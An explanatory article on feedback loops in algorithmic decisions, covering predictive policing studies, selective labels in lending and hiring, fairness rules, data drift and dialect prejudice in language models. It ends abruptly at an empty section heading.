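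In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald objected that the company didn't predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits what the Oakland result can show about forecasts of burglary, which victims often report. But the company left the choice of crimes to its customers, and The Markup found four places where police used the software to predict drug crimes.

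Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study did use a version of Oakland's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. A harder problem is that the survey measured drug use, while arrests can also be for selling, which may be more concentrated in a few places, so some of the 200-fold difference could reflect real differences in drug crime. The survey was also national and may not accurately represent drug use in Oakland's neighbourhoods.

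### An urn that stands for the police record

Ensign and colleagues reduced the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. In the model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol. An urn contains a red ball for every incident on A's record and a black ball for every incident on B's. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send the patrol to the district that the ball represents. If the patrol discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour before the next day's draw.

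This makes an area's chance of a patrol proportional to its recorded crime. In the model, officers also discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, without prejudice or differences in effort, so any error that grows comes from the feedback loop.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and a patrol discovers one incident every two days in either district. Because of past patrols, the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The table shows the expected record after 100 days under three ways of assigning the patrol.

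| Where the patrol goes | Days in A and B | Recorded incidents in A and B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the leading district | 100 and 0 | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| In proportion to the record | 60 and 40 | 90 and 60 | 60% |
| Equally to both | 50 and 50 | 85 and 65 | 57% |

Sending every patrol to A makes the record worse, although the patrols find no more crime per day in A than they would have found in B. Sending patrols in proportion to the record preserves the original error. A has 60% of the balls, so it gets 60% of the patrols and 60% of the discoveries. The expected share after one more discovery is

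0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

and the same calculation applies to every later discovery. The record gets longer, and so looks more reliable, without getting any closer to the truth. Equal patrols do correct it. After 1,000 days they would bring A's share down to 52%.

With proportional patrols, 60% is only the average over many possible histories. In any one history, chance discoveries early on raise or lower the share, and later patrols follow the new share. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and A has only about a 2% chance of ending up with half the record or less. If each district starts with a single incident, every split is equally likely in the long run, including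 one that sends 95% of patrols to one of two identical districts.

### When one district has slightly more crime

Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B (11/21). If n is the number of balls for each district, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

11% × n_B / (10% × n_A + 11% × n_B)

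When the districts have equal records, this chance is 52.4%, which is higher than B's 50% share, so B's share tends to rise. When B has 60% of the record, the chance is 62.3%, so its share still tends to rise. B gets more patrols because of its longer record, and each patrol there is also slightly more likely to find something. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually reaches 100%, however small the difference in crime.

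But "eventually" can be a very long time. In this example, B's record grows roughly as the 1.1th power of A's. If the districts start with equal records, A's has to become about 3.5 billion times as long before B's is nine times as long as A's. If B had twice as much crime as A, A's record would have to grow only ninefold. So the theorem gives the loop's long-run result, but is of little use for predicting what a police force would see in a few years if crime rates were nearly equal.

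One district comes to receive nearly all the patrols sooner when the software discards old incidents, as PredPol did, because each new discovery has a larger effect on a shorter record. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, starting with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 57% of the patrols to the first district, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

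### Discounting discoveries from frequent patrols

In Ensign and colleagues' correction, the police draw a second ball after a patrol discovers a crime, and add the discovery to the record only if that ball has the other district's colour. A discovery in a district that gets 90% of the patrols therefore has a 10% chance of entering the record, while a discovery in the other district has a 90% chance.

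This works because the current record doesn't affect the ratio in which new balls arrive. If s is A's share of the balls and λ_A and λ_B are the discovery rates, the chance of adding a ball for A on a given day is s × λ_A × (1 − s), and the chance for B is (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both contain s × (1 − s), so the ratio is λ_A to λ_B. Over time, the new balls outnumber the original ones and the record approaches the true ratio.

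In the example with equal crime, 100 days of proportional patrols produce 30 discoveries in A and 20 in B. The correction keeps about 40% of those in A and 60% of those in B, which is 12 in each. The record becomes 72 and 52, and A's share falls from 60% to 58%. The share falls slowly because the method discards about half of the discoveries. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps every discovery but divides each one by the chance that a patrol would go to the area where it was made. That adds 30/0.6 = 50 to A and 20/0.4 = 50 to B, and A's share falls to 55%.

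Both methods need every district to have some chance of a patrol, because no adjustment can recover information about a place that officers never visit. If the police always go to the leading district, the second draw never picks the other one, and the record stays at 60 and 40.

A police force could apply the correction without access to the software's inner workings, because it only filters the incidents that go in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's own algorithm in 300 simulations, each covering a year. Without the filter, patrol rates varied widely between simulations and didn't settle at the correct split. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

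However, the correction removes only the effect of how often patrols visit. If officers stop more people in A than in B during the same number of hours, A will have a higher discovery rate, and the corrected record will still show that difference. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail when discovered or reported incidents don't track actual crime. They expect the solution to extend to many districts, but they tested it only on pairs of districts.

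### Crimes that residents report

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents of each district in the equal-crime example also report one incident every two days. After 100 days of proportional patrols, A has 140 of the 250 recorded incidents (56%) instead of 90 of 150 (60%). In the long run, A's share returns to half.

Some error remains when crime rates differ between areas. When Ensign and colleagues gave discovered and reported incidents equal weight in the Oakland urn, the result was much closer to the correct 57%, but still too high. By their formula, the long-run share is about 60%, compared with 100% for discoveries alone. This small error suggests that the runaway version of the loop matters most for crimes that few people report, such as drug offences. In their simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm seemed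 to remain vulnerable even with a large number of reported incidents.

These results assume that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of unequal reporting by Akpinar and colleagues, who used simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They deleted crimes from the data according to how often victims in each district report them. Two forecasting models then predicted fewer hotspots in the districts with less reporting, whatever the actual amount of crime. People who don't call the police because they distrust them could therefore get too little protection. Giving less weight to crimes that patrols discover wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from unequal reporting by victims.

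### The field trial in Los Angeles

Unlike the simulations, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined real policing, in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers didn't know which of the two had made it. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

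The ethnic make-up of those arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The table gives the figures for the boxes, with arrests on the algorithm's days in North Hollywood adjusted because there were fewer of those days.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Black or Latino share, analyst | Black or Latino share, algorithm |
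|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 76% | 75% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 82% | 81% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 94% | 97% |

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes instead of analysts, but total arrests in each division didn't change significantly. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in Foothill.

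This is good evidence that switching from the analysts to the algorithm didn't make arrests noticeably more skewed by ethnicity during the trial. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm was unbiased, because the analysts may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Few arrests took place inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that might matter if it persisted in a larger trial. The researchers also didn't have enough data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

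The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated at random in the same divisions, so incidents recorded on one day could affect both maps later. A slowly growing distortion would have appeared on both kinds of day and cancelled out in the comparison. The trial's predictions also covered crimes that victims usually report to the police, for which the loop should be weak. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for arrests or for crimes where officers have more discretion. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol.

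### A comparison with older methods in Baltimore

Police concentrated patrols on high-crime areas before they had forecasting software, so abandoning a biased algorithm may mean returning to hotspot maps that are also biased. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods by using Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019. They tested PredPol's algorithm and hotspot maps based on either a month or a year of past crimes. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Each day's detected crimes, and in some versions reported ones, were added to the data for the next day's forecast.

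Semsar and colleagues ran eight versions of the simulation, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight. In five, it had the smallest average difference between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police. But patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight versions with PredPol, compared with six with the one-month map and three with the one-year map. A short trial could therefore favour PredPol even if it did worse later. The researchers didn't run the simulation for longer, because changes in real crime would have been hard to separate from the effect of the feedback loop.

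The racial direction of the bias depended on the training data. PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most versions when it was trained on all recorded crimes. The loop widens existing gaps in recorded crime between neighbourhoods, so it can harm different groups in different cities.

The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes, and assumed that every neighbourhood reported the same share. Any bias in the police record therefore counted as true crime. The results measure what the feedback loop added to that record, while Lum and Isaac used their comparison with drug use to try to measure the bias in the record itself. The simulation also ignored the possibility that patrols deter crime.

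### The software now in use

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, citing budget reasons, after the police department's inspector general could not determine whether the software worked. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland did so in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. By the end of 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies The Markup had studied were still PredPol customers.

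The forecasts may not have been much use either. For The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 for places in Plainfield, New Jersey, that the police hadn't patrolled, so officers couldn't have prevented the crimes by being there. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime. Crime is rare in any one small box during a single shift, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the software did worse than an analyst would have. But an officer sent to one of these boxes would almost never have found the predicted crime.

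SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, took over Geolitica's customers, according to the R Street Institute. SoundThinking (2025) reported that its patrol-management product, ResourceRouter, more than doubled its number of customers in 2024. The company says ResourceRouter "streamlines patrol operations", while Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department* lists it as predictive policing. Forecasts are now often part of a larger package, which makes it harder for outsiders to study their effects separately.

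Independent evidence is still scarce. The R Street review cites a 2024 survey of 161 studies of place-based prediction, only six of which met the strongest standard of evidence. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one participant called for an agency that would evaluate policing technology the way the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates medicines.

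The R Street review favours risk terrain modelling, which predicts crime from physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. More patrols can lengthen a list of past incidents, but they don't increase the number of these features. But the model still has to use recorded crimes to learn which features matter, and vacant buildings could easily be a proxy for race or poverty.

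Some newer systems assess individuals instead of places. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) writes that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from automatic licence-plate readers and flag vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. If a system is trained on the results of such stops, the feedback loop could form around types of driver instead of districts, because officers find nothing on drivers they don't stop.

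## Lenders and employers that learn only from the people they accept

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer finds out how people work only if it hires them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The data used to train the next version of the model therefore doesn't show which rejections were mistakes. Police, by contrast, hear about some crimes on streets they don't patrol, because residents report them.

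### An error that the records never correct

Suppose 60% of a group would repay a loan, and a lender approves the group if it expects more than 50% to repay. The lender starts with the records of 20 past borrowers from the group. By bad luck, only nine of them (45%) repaid, so the lender rejects everyone in the group. It retrains its model every year, but it has no new loans to the group to learn from, so its estimate stays at 45%.

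A lender that learns only from approved borrowers can discover that it was too optimistic about a group, but not that it was too pessimistic, because it gets no repayment data from a group it rejects. If the true repayment rate were 45% and the first 20 loans suggested 60%, the lender would approve the group, see more than half of the new borrowers default, and lower its estimate. Small groups are more likely to be underestimated because their early records are short. When the true rate is 60%, the repayment rate in a record of 20 loans is 50% or less about 24% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time for 200 loans.

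Deleting the protected trait doesn't prevent this. A model trained without the trait can make the same error about a district or a college, and the error then mostly affects whichever group is concentrated there.

### What a few random approvals cost and teach

The lender could approve a small random share of the people it would otherwise reject. Suppose 1,000 members of the group apply each year and the lender approves 50 of them by lottery. Each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $1,000, so the lender breaks even if 50% of the loans are repaid. It estimates that only 45% will be, so it expects to lose $5,000 on these loans.

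In fact about 30 of the 50 borrowers repay, and the lender gains about $10,000. The group's record is now 39 repaid loans out of 70, or 56%, so the lender starts approving everyone in the group, which earns it about $200,000 a year. Bad luck could still mislead the lender, but the record has an 84% chance of passing 50% after the first year, and each further lottery adds evidence.

If the early sample had been right, the lottery would have cost about $5,000 a year and confirmed the rejections. The lender can limit that cost by offering smaller loans or by shrinking the lottery as evidence builds up. It shouldn't let loan officers pick the 50 most promising applicants instead, because those people would probably repay more often than the rest of the group and make the group look safer than it is.

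### A hiring rule that rewards uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a more selective method than a lottery. It used 88,666 applications that a large US company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without meeting them, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

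The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both predicted the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept a job offer, and at first they learned from the people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Some hiring systems also learn from applicants who were never interviewed and count them all as failures, although some of them might have received and accepted an offer after an interview.

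The first algorithm used ordinary supervised learning, as most hiring software does, and picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much each characteristic varies in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in those data. With the weight of 1.96, the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

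Suppose the only characteristic is a theatre degree, which 10 of 100 people in the training data have. V is 9, and the square root is 0.9/3 = 0.30 for someone with the degree and 0.1/3 = 0.03 for someone without it. With 1,000 people in the same proportions, the figures fall to 0.09 and 0.01. Because the bonus shrinks as the training data grows, the algorithm keeps selecting people from a group in the long run only if the group's members do well.

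Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on the applicants from January 2018 onwards and retrained the algorithms after every 100 applications. Each algorithm chose as many people as the recruiters had chosen.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

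The ordinary algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the one with the bonus more than doubled it, even though diversity was not part of its goal. The hire rate was about five points lower with the bonus than with the ordinary algorithm, but both algorithms seemed to do far better than the recruiters.

The algorithms' hire rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. The researchers filled the gap by reweighting the applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviewees counted as 20. The estimates would be wrong if recruiters spotted strengths that the data don't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. Applicants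 picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient recruiters, which suggests that the recruiters had little insight beyond what was in the data.

It is less clear whether the algorithm with the bonus learned anything useful from its exploration. Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning in either algorithm over the 16 months. They used old records, so an algorithm could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also chosen to interview. The evidence for faster learning comes from a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would hire all of them. The algorithm with the bonus detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so got little data on them. The label could also be biased, because it depends on whom managers chose to hire.

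The researchers then removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data used by the algorithm with the bonus. The Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and its estimated hire rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. With race included, the algorithm had given a smaller bonus for being Asian because most applicants were Asian. Without it, the algorithm could use only these applicants' education and work histories, which were less common, so it treated them as unusual. Removing a trait can therefore change which applicants an algorithm explores as well as what it predicts.

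### Who pays for exploration

In hiring, the company pays for the extra interviews that don't lead to a hire, and the candidates lose some time. When the number of interviews is fixed, other applicants also miss out on interviews. The Asian share of interviewees was 57% when recruiters chose and 43% when the algorithm with the bonus chose, so some people lost an interview to someone the company knew less about.

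A lending lottery can hurt the borrowers it selects. If 60% of the 50 lottery winners repay, the other 20 default, and a default makes it harder for them to borrow again. They are harmed so that the lender can judge later applicants better. Competitors could also see the repayments in credit files and start lending to the same group without running a lottery, which gives each lender a reason to wait for another to go first. A regulator or public fund could share the lender's losses, but that wouldn't repair a borrower's credit record.

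### When badly served users leave

Rejection isn't the only reason people disappear from the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, whose users can simply stop using them. In their model, the number of users from group k changes in each round according to

next round's users = current users × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

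where Rₖ is the group's average error, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of new users.

Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups join in every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals that group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 then leave in each round, and a group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. The second group supplies a third of the data, so retraining the model to minimise the average error will favour the first group. This raises the second group's error rate, and more of its users leave.

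A gap can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size, with a model that initially worked about equally well for both. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then made the model more accurate for the larger group and less accurate for the smaller one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

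Their remedy changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the average of

(loss − η)², counting only examples whose loss exceeds η

If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 counts for 0, one with a loss of 0.6 counts for 0.01, and one with a loss of 0.9 counts for 0.16. Training therefore focuses on the users the model serves worst, whoever they are, and requires no data on protected traits. In the simulation, this kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

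The researchers also tested the method on software that suggests the next word as a person types. They paid 1,000 people to copy out tweets written in either African American English or standard American English, and asked whether they would keep using the software. They then used the answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. The method raised the share of people who would keep using the software from 70% to 85% for the African American English tweets, and slightly lowered it for the other tweets. But the participants were copying assigned tweets, and people who write that way themselves might react differently.

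Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or college places, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the group that needs protection. They might also have wrong labels, in which case the method would fit the model more closely to the errors. People may also leave for different reasons in these settings. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) assumes that loan and job applicants stay if they are approved, regardless of how accurate the decision was.

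### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

The obvious response to a group's disappearance is to require more approvals. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this can help or harm the group, depending on how many loans the rule adds. They assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The change in a group's average score is

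Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves, and Δ(x) is the average change in score if they get a loan. The rule helps if it raises this sum above what it would be without the rule, and causes an outright decline if the sum falls below zero.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The lender needs an 80% chance to break even, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. Suppose also that in a disadvantaged group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance, and 50% have a 50% chance. A loan would change their scores by an average of +35, +5 and −25 points respectively.

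| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +7 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 56% | +7 |
| 84% | 0 |
| 100% | −4 |

If a fairness rule raises the group's approval rate from 20% to anything below 56%, its average score rises more than it would without the rule. At 56%, the average score rises by the same amount either way. Between 56% and 84%, it rises by less than it would without the rule, and above 84% it falls.

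Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal approval rates or equal true-positive rates can lead to any of these results. Equal approval rates are most likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then keeps the larger group's approval rate close to its most profitable level and raises the smaller group's rate to match. Equal true-positive rates often avoid this, but they can make a lender approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

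Such rules are more likely to help when the lender underestimates a group, as in the example with the 20 early loans, because it starts out approving too few people. The lender might not be able to tell this from its own records, so it would need something like the lottery to find out. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender could instead seek the largest rise in the group's average score while accepting a limited loss of profit. To do this, it would have to predict accurately how loans change scores. Their model also assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group, which probably wasn't true of the borrowers on the fintech platform. The model covers only one round of lending and leaves out any harm from being refused.

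### Five kinds of feedback loop

These cases differ in what a decision changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses that difference to sort feedback loops into five kinds.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or uses the service | Users with a poorly recognised accent give up on a voice assistant |
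| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A default lowers a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only by approved borrowers |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

The patrol urn is an example of the fourth kind of loop. The fifth kind can make a wrong prediction come true. If a lender wrongly considers a borrower risky and charges a higher rate, the borrower may default because of that rate. A system can contain several loops, and lending can contain all five.

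Some feedback loops reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends an item to users according to how often they have clicked on similar items. Two groups were equally interested in the item, but the initial records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error disappeared as new clicks updated the records, because the site kept collecting accurate information about the second group.

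In another of their simulations, the site recorded a user's reaction only if it had recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the first group, which was more interested on average, but took much longer for the second. Predictions for the second group improved only because random errors in the records led the site to recommend the item to a few of its members, much as a lottery leads a lender to accept some applicants it would otherwise reject.

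### Applicants who respond to the model

People also change their behaviour to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call the result an adversarial loop, though the behaviour may be harmless or even useful. For example, a student who learns more mathematics to get into college is better prepared. But practising only for the entrance test may raise a student's score without improving their preparation, and opening extra credit accounts can make a borrower look safer without making repayment more likely.

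Lenders then retrain their models on applicants who have adapted to the old ones. Suppose a lender approves only groups in which at least 75% of people repay. It accepts people with two credit accounts, 80% of whom repay, and rejects people with one, 60% of whom repay. Applicants learn this, and for every 100 people who already had two accounts, another 100 open a second one. If the newcomers still repay 60% of the time, the rate for everyone with two accounts falls to 70%, and the retrained model rejects them all, including those who already had two. If the newcomers later close their extra accounts, the lender won't see the rate recover, because it no longer lends to people with two accounts. When opening an account costs money or requires inside knowledge, people who lack the money or knowledge also miss out before the model is retrained.

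Researchers sometimes look for a stable point, which is a model that stays the same when a developer retrains it on the data its use produces. A stable model is predictable, but it can still be unfair or inaccurate. For example, the lender that rejected a whole group because of 20 loans had reached a stable point.

### Changes that the model does not cause

Drift is a change in the population that would have happened even without the model. Deho, Bewong and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *Is It Still Fair?* (2025). In covariate drift, the mix of inputs changes, for example because more low earners apply for loans, but people with the same inputs have the same outcomes as before. In concept drift, people with the same inputs have different outcomes than before, perhaps because rents have risen and the same income no longer covers repayments. In target drift, the outcome becomes more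 or less common, but the people with each outcome have the same mix of inputs as before.

A lender has to distinguish drift from a feedback loop because retraining on recent data can correct for drift but may strengthen a loop. Random approvals also help lenders tell the two apart, because they show how people repay when the model hasn't selected them.

Deho and colleagues tested whether fairness corrections still work after data drifts. They combined seven correction methods with standard algorithms and applied them to five datasets. Two covered students' online activity in courses at an Australian university, one covered bank fraud, and the others were Adult and Compas. They trained each model on the earliest data and tested it on two later periods. Adult and Compas have no dates, so the researchers altered them to simulate drift.

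None of the methods stayed both fair and accurate across all the datasets and measures. In one university course, the method with the largest selection-rate gap in the first two periods had the smallest gap in 2020, during the pandemic, so a developer who chose a method by its early results would have rejected it. A method that penalises unfairness during training held up relatively well, especially on the fraud data.

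It was also hard to predict from the drift which group would suffer. When one group's inputs changed more than the other's, the gap sometimes moved in that group's favour and sometimes against it. More drift didn't always mean a larger gap, but gaps tended to be large when the most important inputs changed a lot and differently for each group, as in the other university course. Deho and colleagues assumed that only the mix of inputs had changed. That is doubtful for 2020, when the link between online activity and passing a course may well have changed too.

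### Keeping a running estimate of the gap

Since nobody can reliably predict how a gap will move, Deho and colleagues call for continuous monitoring. A simple method is to update an estimate every month:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × this month's gap

If the selection-rate gap jumps from 4 points to 12 and stays there, the running estimate rises to 5.6 after one month, 7.9 after three and 9.9 after six. It reacts slowly but is much steadier than the monthly figures. If 100 members of each group apply every month and the lender approves about half of them, chance alone gives the monthly gap a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with about 2.4 points for the running estimate. Giving more weight to the latest month would reveal real changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

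A lender can update the selection-rate gap as soon as it makes its decisions. It can't calculate the true-positive gap until it knows who repaid, so for three-year loans the latest complete figures cover decisions made three years ago, possibly by a model no longer in use. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning. But they are a different label from final repayment, and using them may make a group look riskier than it is if its members often pay late but repay in full.

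Measuring the true-positive gap also requires outcomes for some people the model would reject. Suppose a lender approves a random 5% of them. In one group, 300 borrowers whom the model approved repay, and so do 10 who were approved at random. Each of those 10 represents about 20 similar applicants, so about 500 people in the group would have repaid, and the model approved 60% of them. Without the random approvals, the lender would know of no wrongly rejected applicants, and the rate would look like 100%. An estimate based on 10 people is rough, so for small groups the lender needs to approve a larger share at random or collect outcomes for longer.

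All these calculations require each person's group, even if the model doesn't use it. A lender can keep that information separate from the model's inputs, but many US lenders have only estimates of it. If the groups are the same size and the estimates are right 90% of the time, a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. A lender can still detect changes in the gap if the estimates stay equally accurate. But if people move house and an address-based method becomes less accurate, the measured gap will shrink even though the lender's decisions are no fairer.

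## Language models that react to dialect and keep learning after release

An auditor can estimate a borrower's race from a surname and an address. The way people write can also be a proxy for race, and a language model may need only a sentence or two to pick it up. African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, has its own grammar, so a text in AAE can hint at the writer's race without mentioning it.

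### The same meaning in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect alone changes what models predict about a person. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the models assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

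For paired texts, they could measure a word's link to AAE by the average of

log [P(word | AAE text) / P(word | standard text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

Hofmann and colleagues also used unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect. These are closer to what an employer would see, but they can't show whether a model is reacting to the dialect or the topic. The main results combine both kinds of text, which gave similar results overall.

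The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In three of the older models, the five words most strongly linked to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The researchers compared the words that the models linked to AAE with surveys, going back to 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe African Americans. The models' words were more negative than those in any of the surveys.

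The models were also less likely to link AAE speakers to jobs in general. The link was weakest for jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and strongest for jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's link to AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

The models judged imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard ones. No court decides cases like this, so the figures show the direction of dialect's effect on a model but not how large the effect would be in a real trial.

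Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test with Appalachian English and with texts containing artificial errors. Neither could adequately explain the results for AAE, so the models weren't simply reacting to unusual spelling or grammar. They think the models picked up the stereotypes from web pages, including parodies of the dialect. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so if people on the web often describe AAE speakers as lazy, a model that learns to predict what those people write also learns the stereotype.

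### What human feedback changed

Many developers follow this first stage of training with preference training, which uses people's opinions of a model's answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the better answer a higher score. A standard formula for this is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

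A model learns to avoid openly racist answers if people consistently reject them. But someone who sees it suggest a cook's job to one writer can't tell that it would have suggested a professor's job if the same message had been in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

They tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. The table gives favourability scores, on a scale from −2 to 2, for the adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans.

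| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small change in the second isn't. Human feedback therefore seems to have reduced open prejudice without changing the reaction to dialect. This makes the prejudice harder to notice, because a tester who only asks about African Americans will get positive answers. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but reacted more strongly to dialect.

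### Dialect tests since GPT-4

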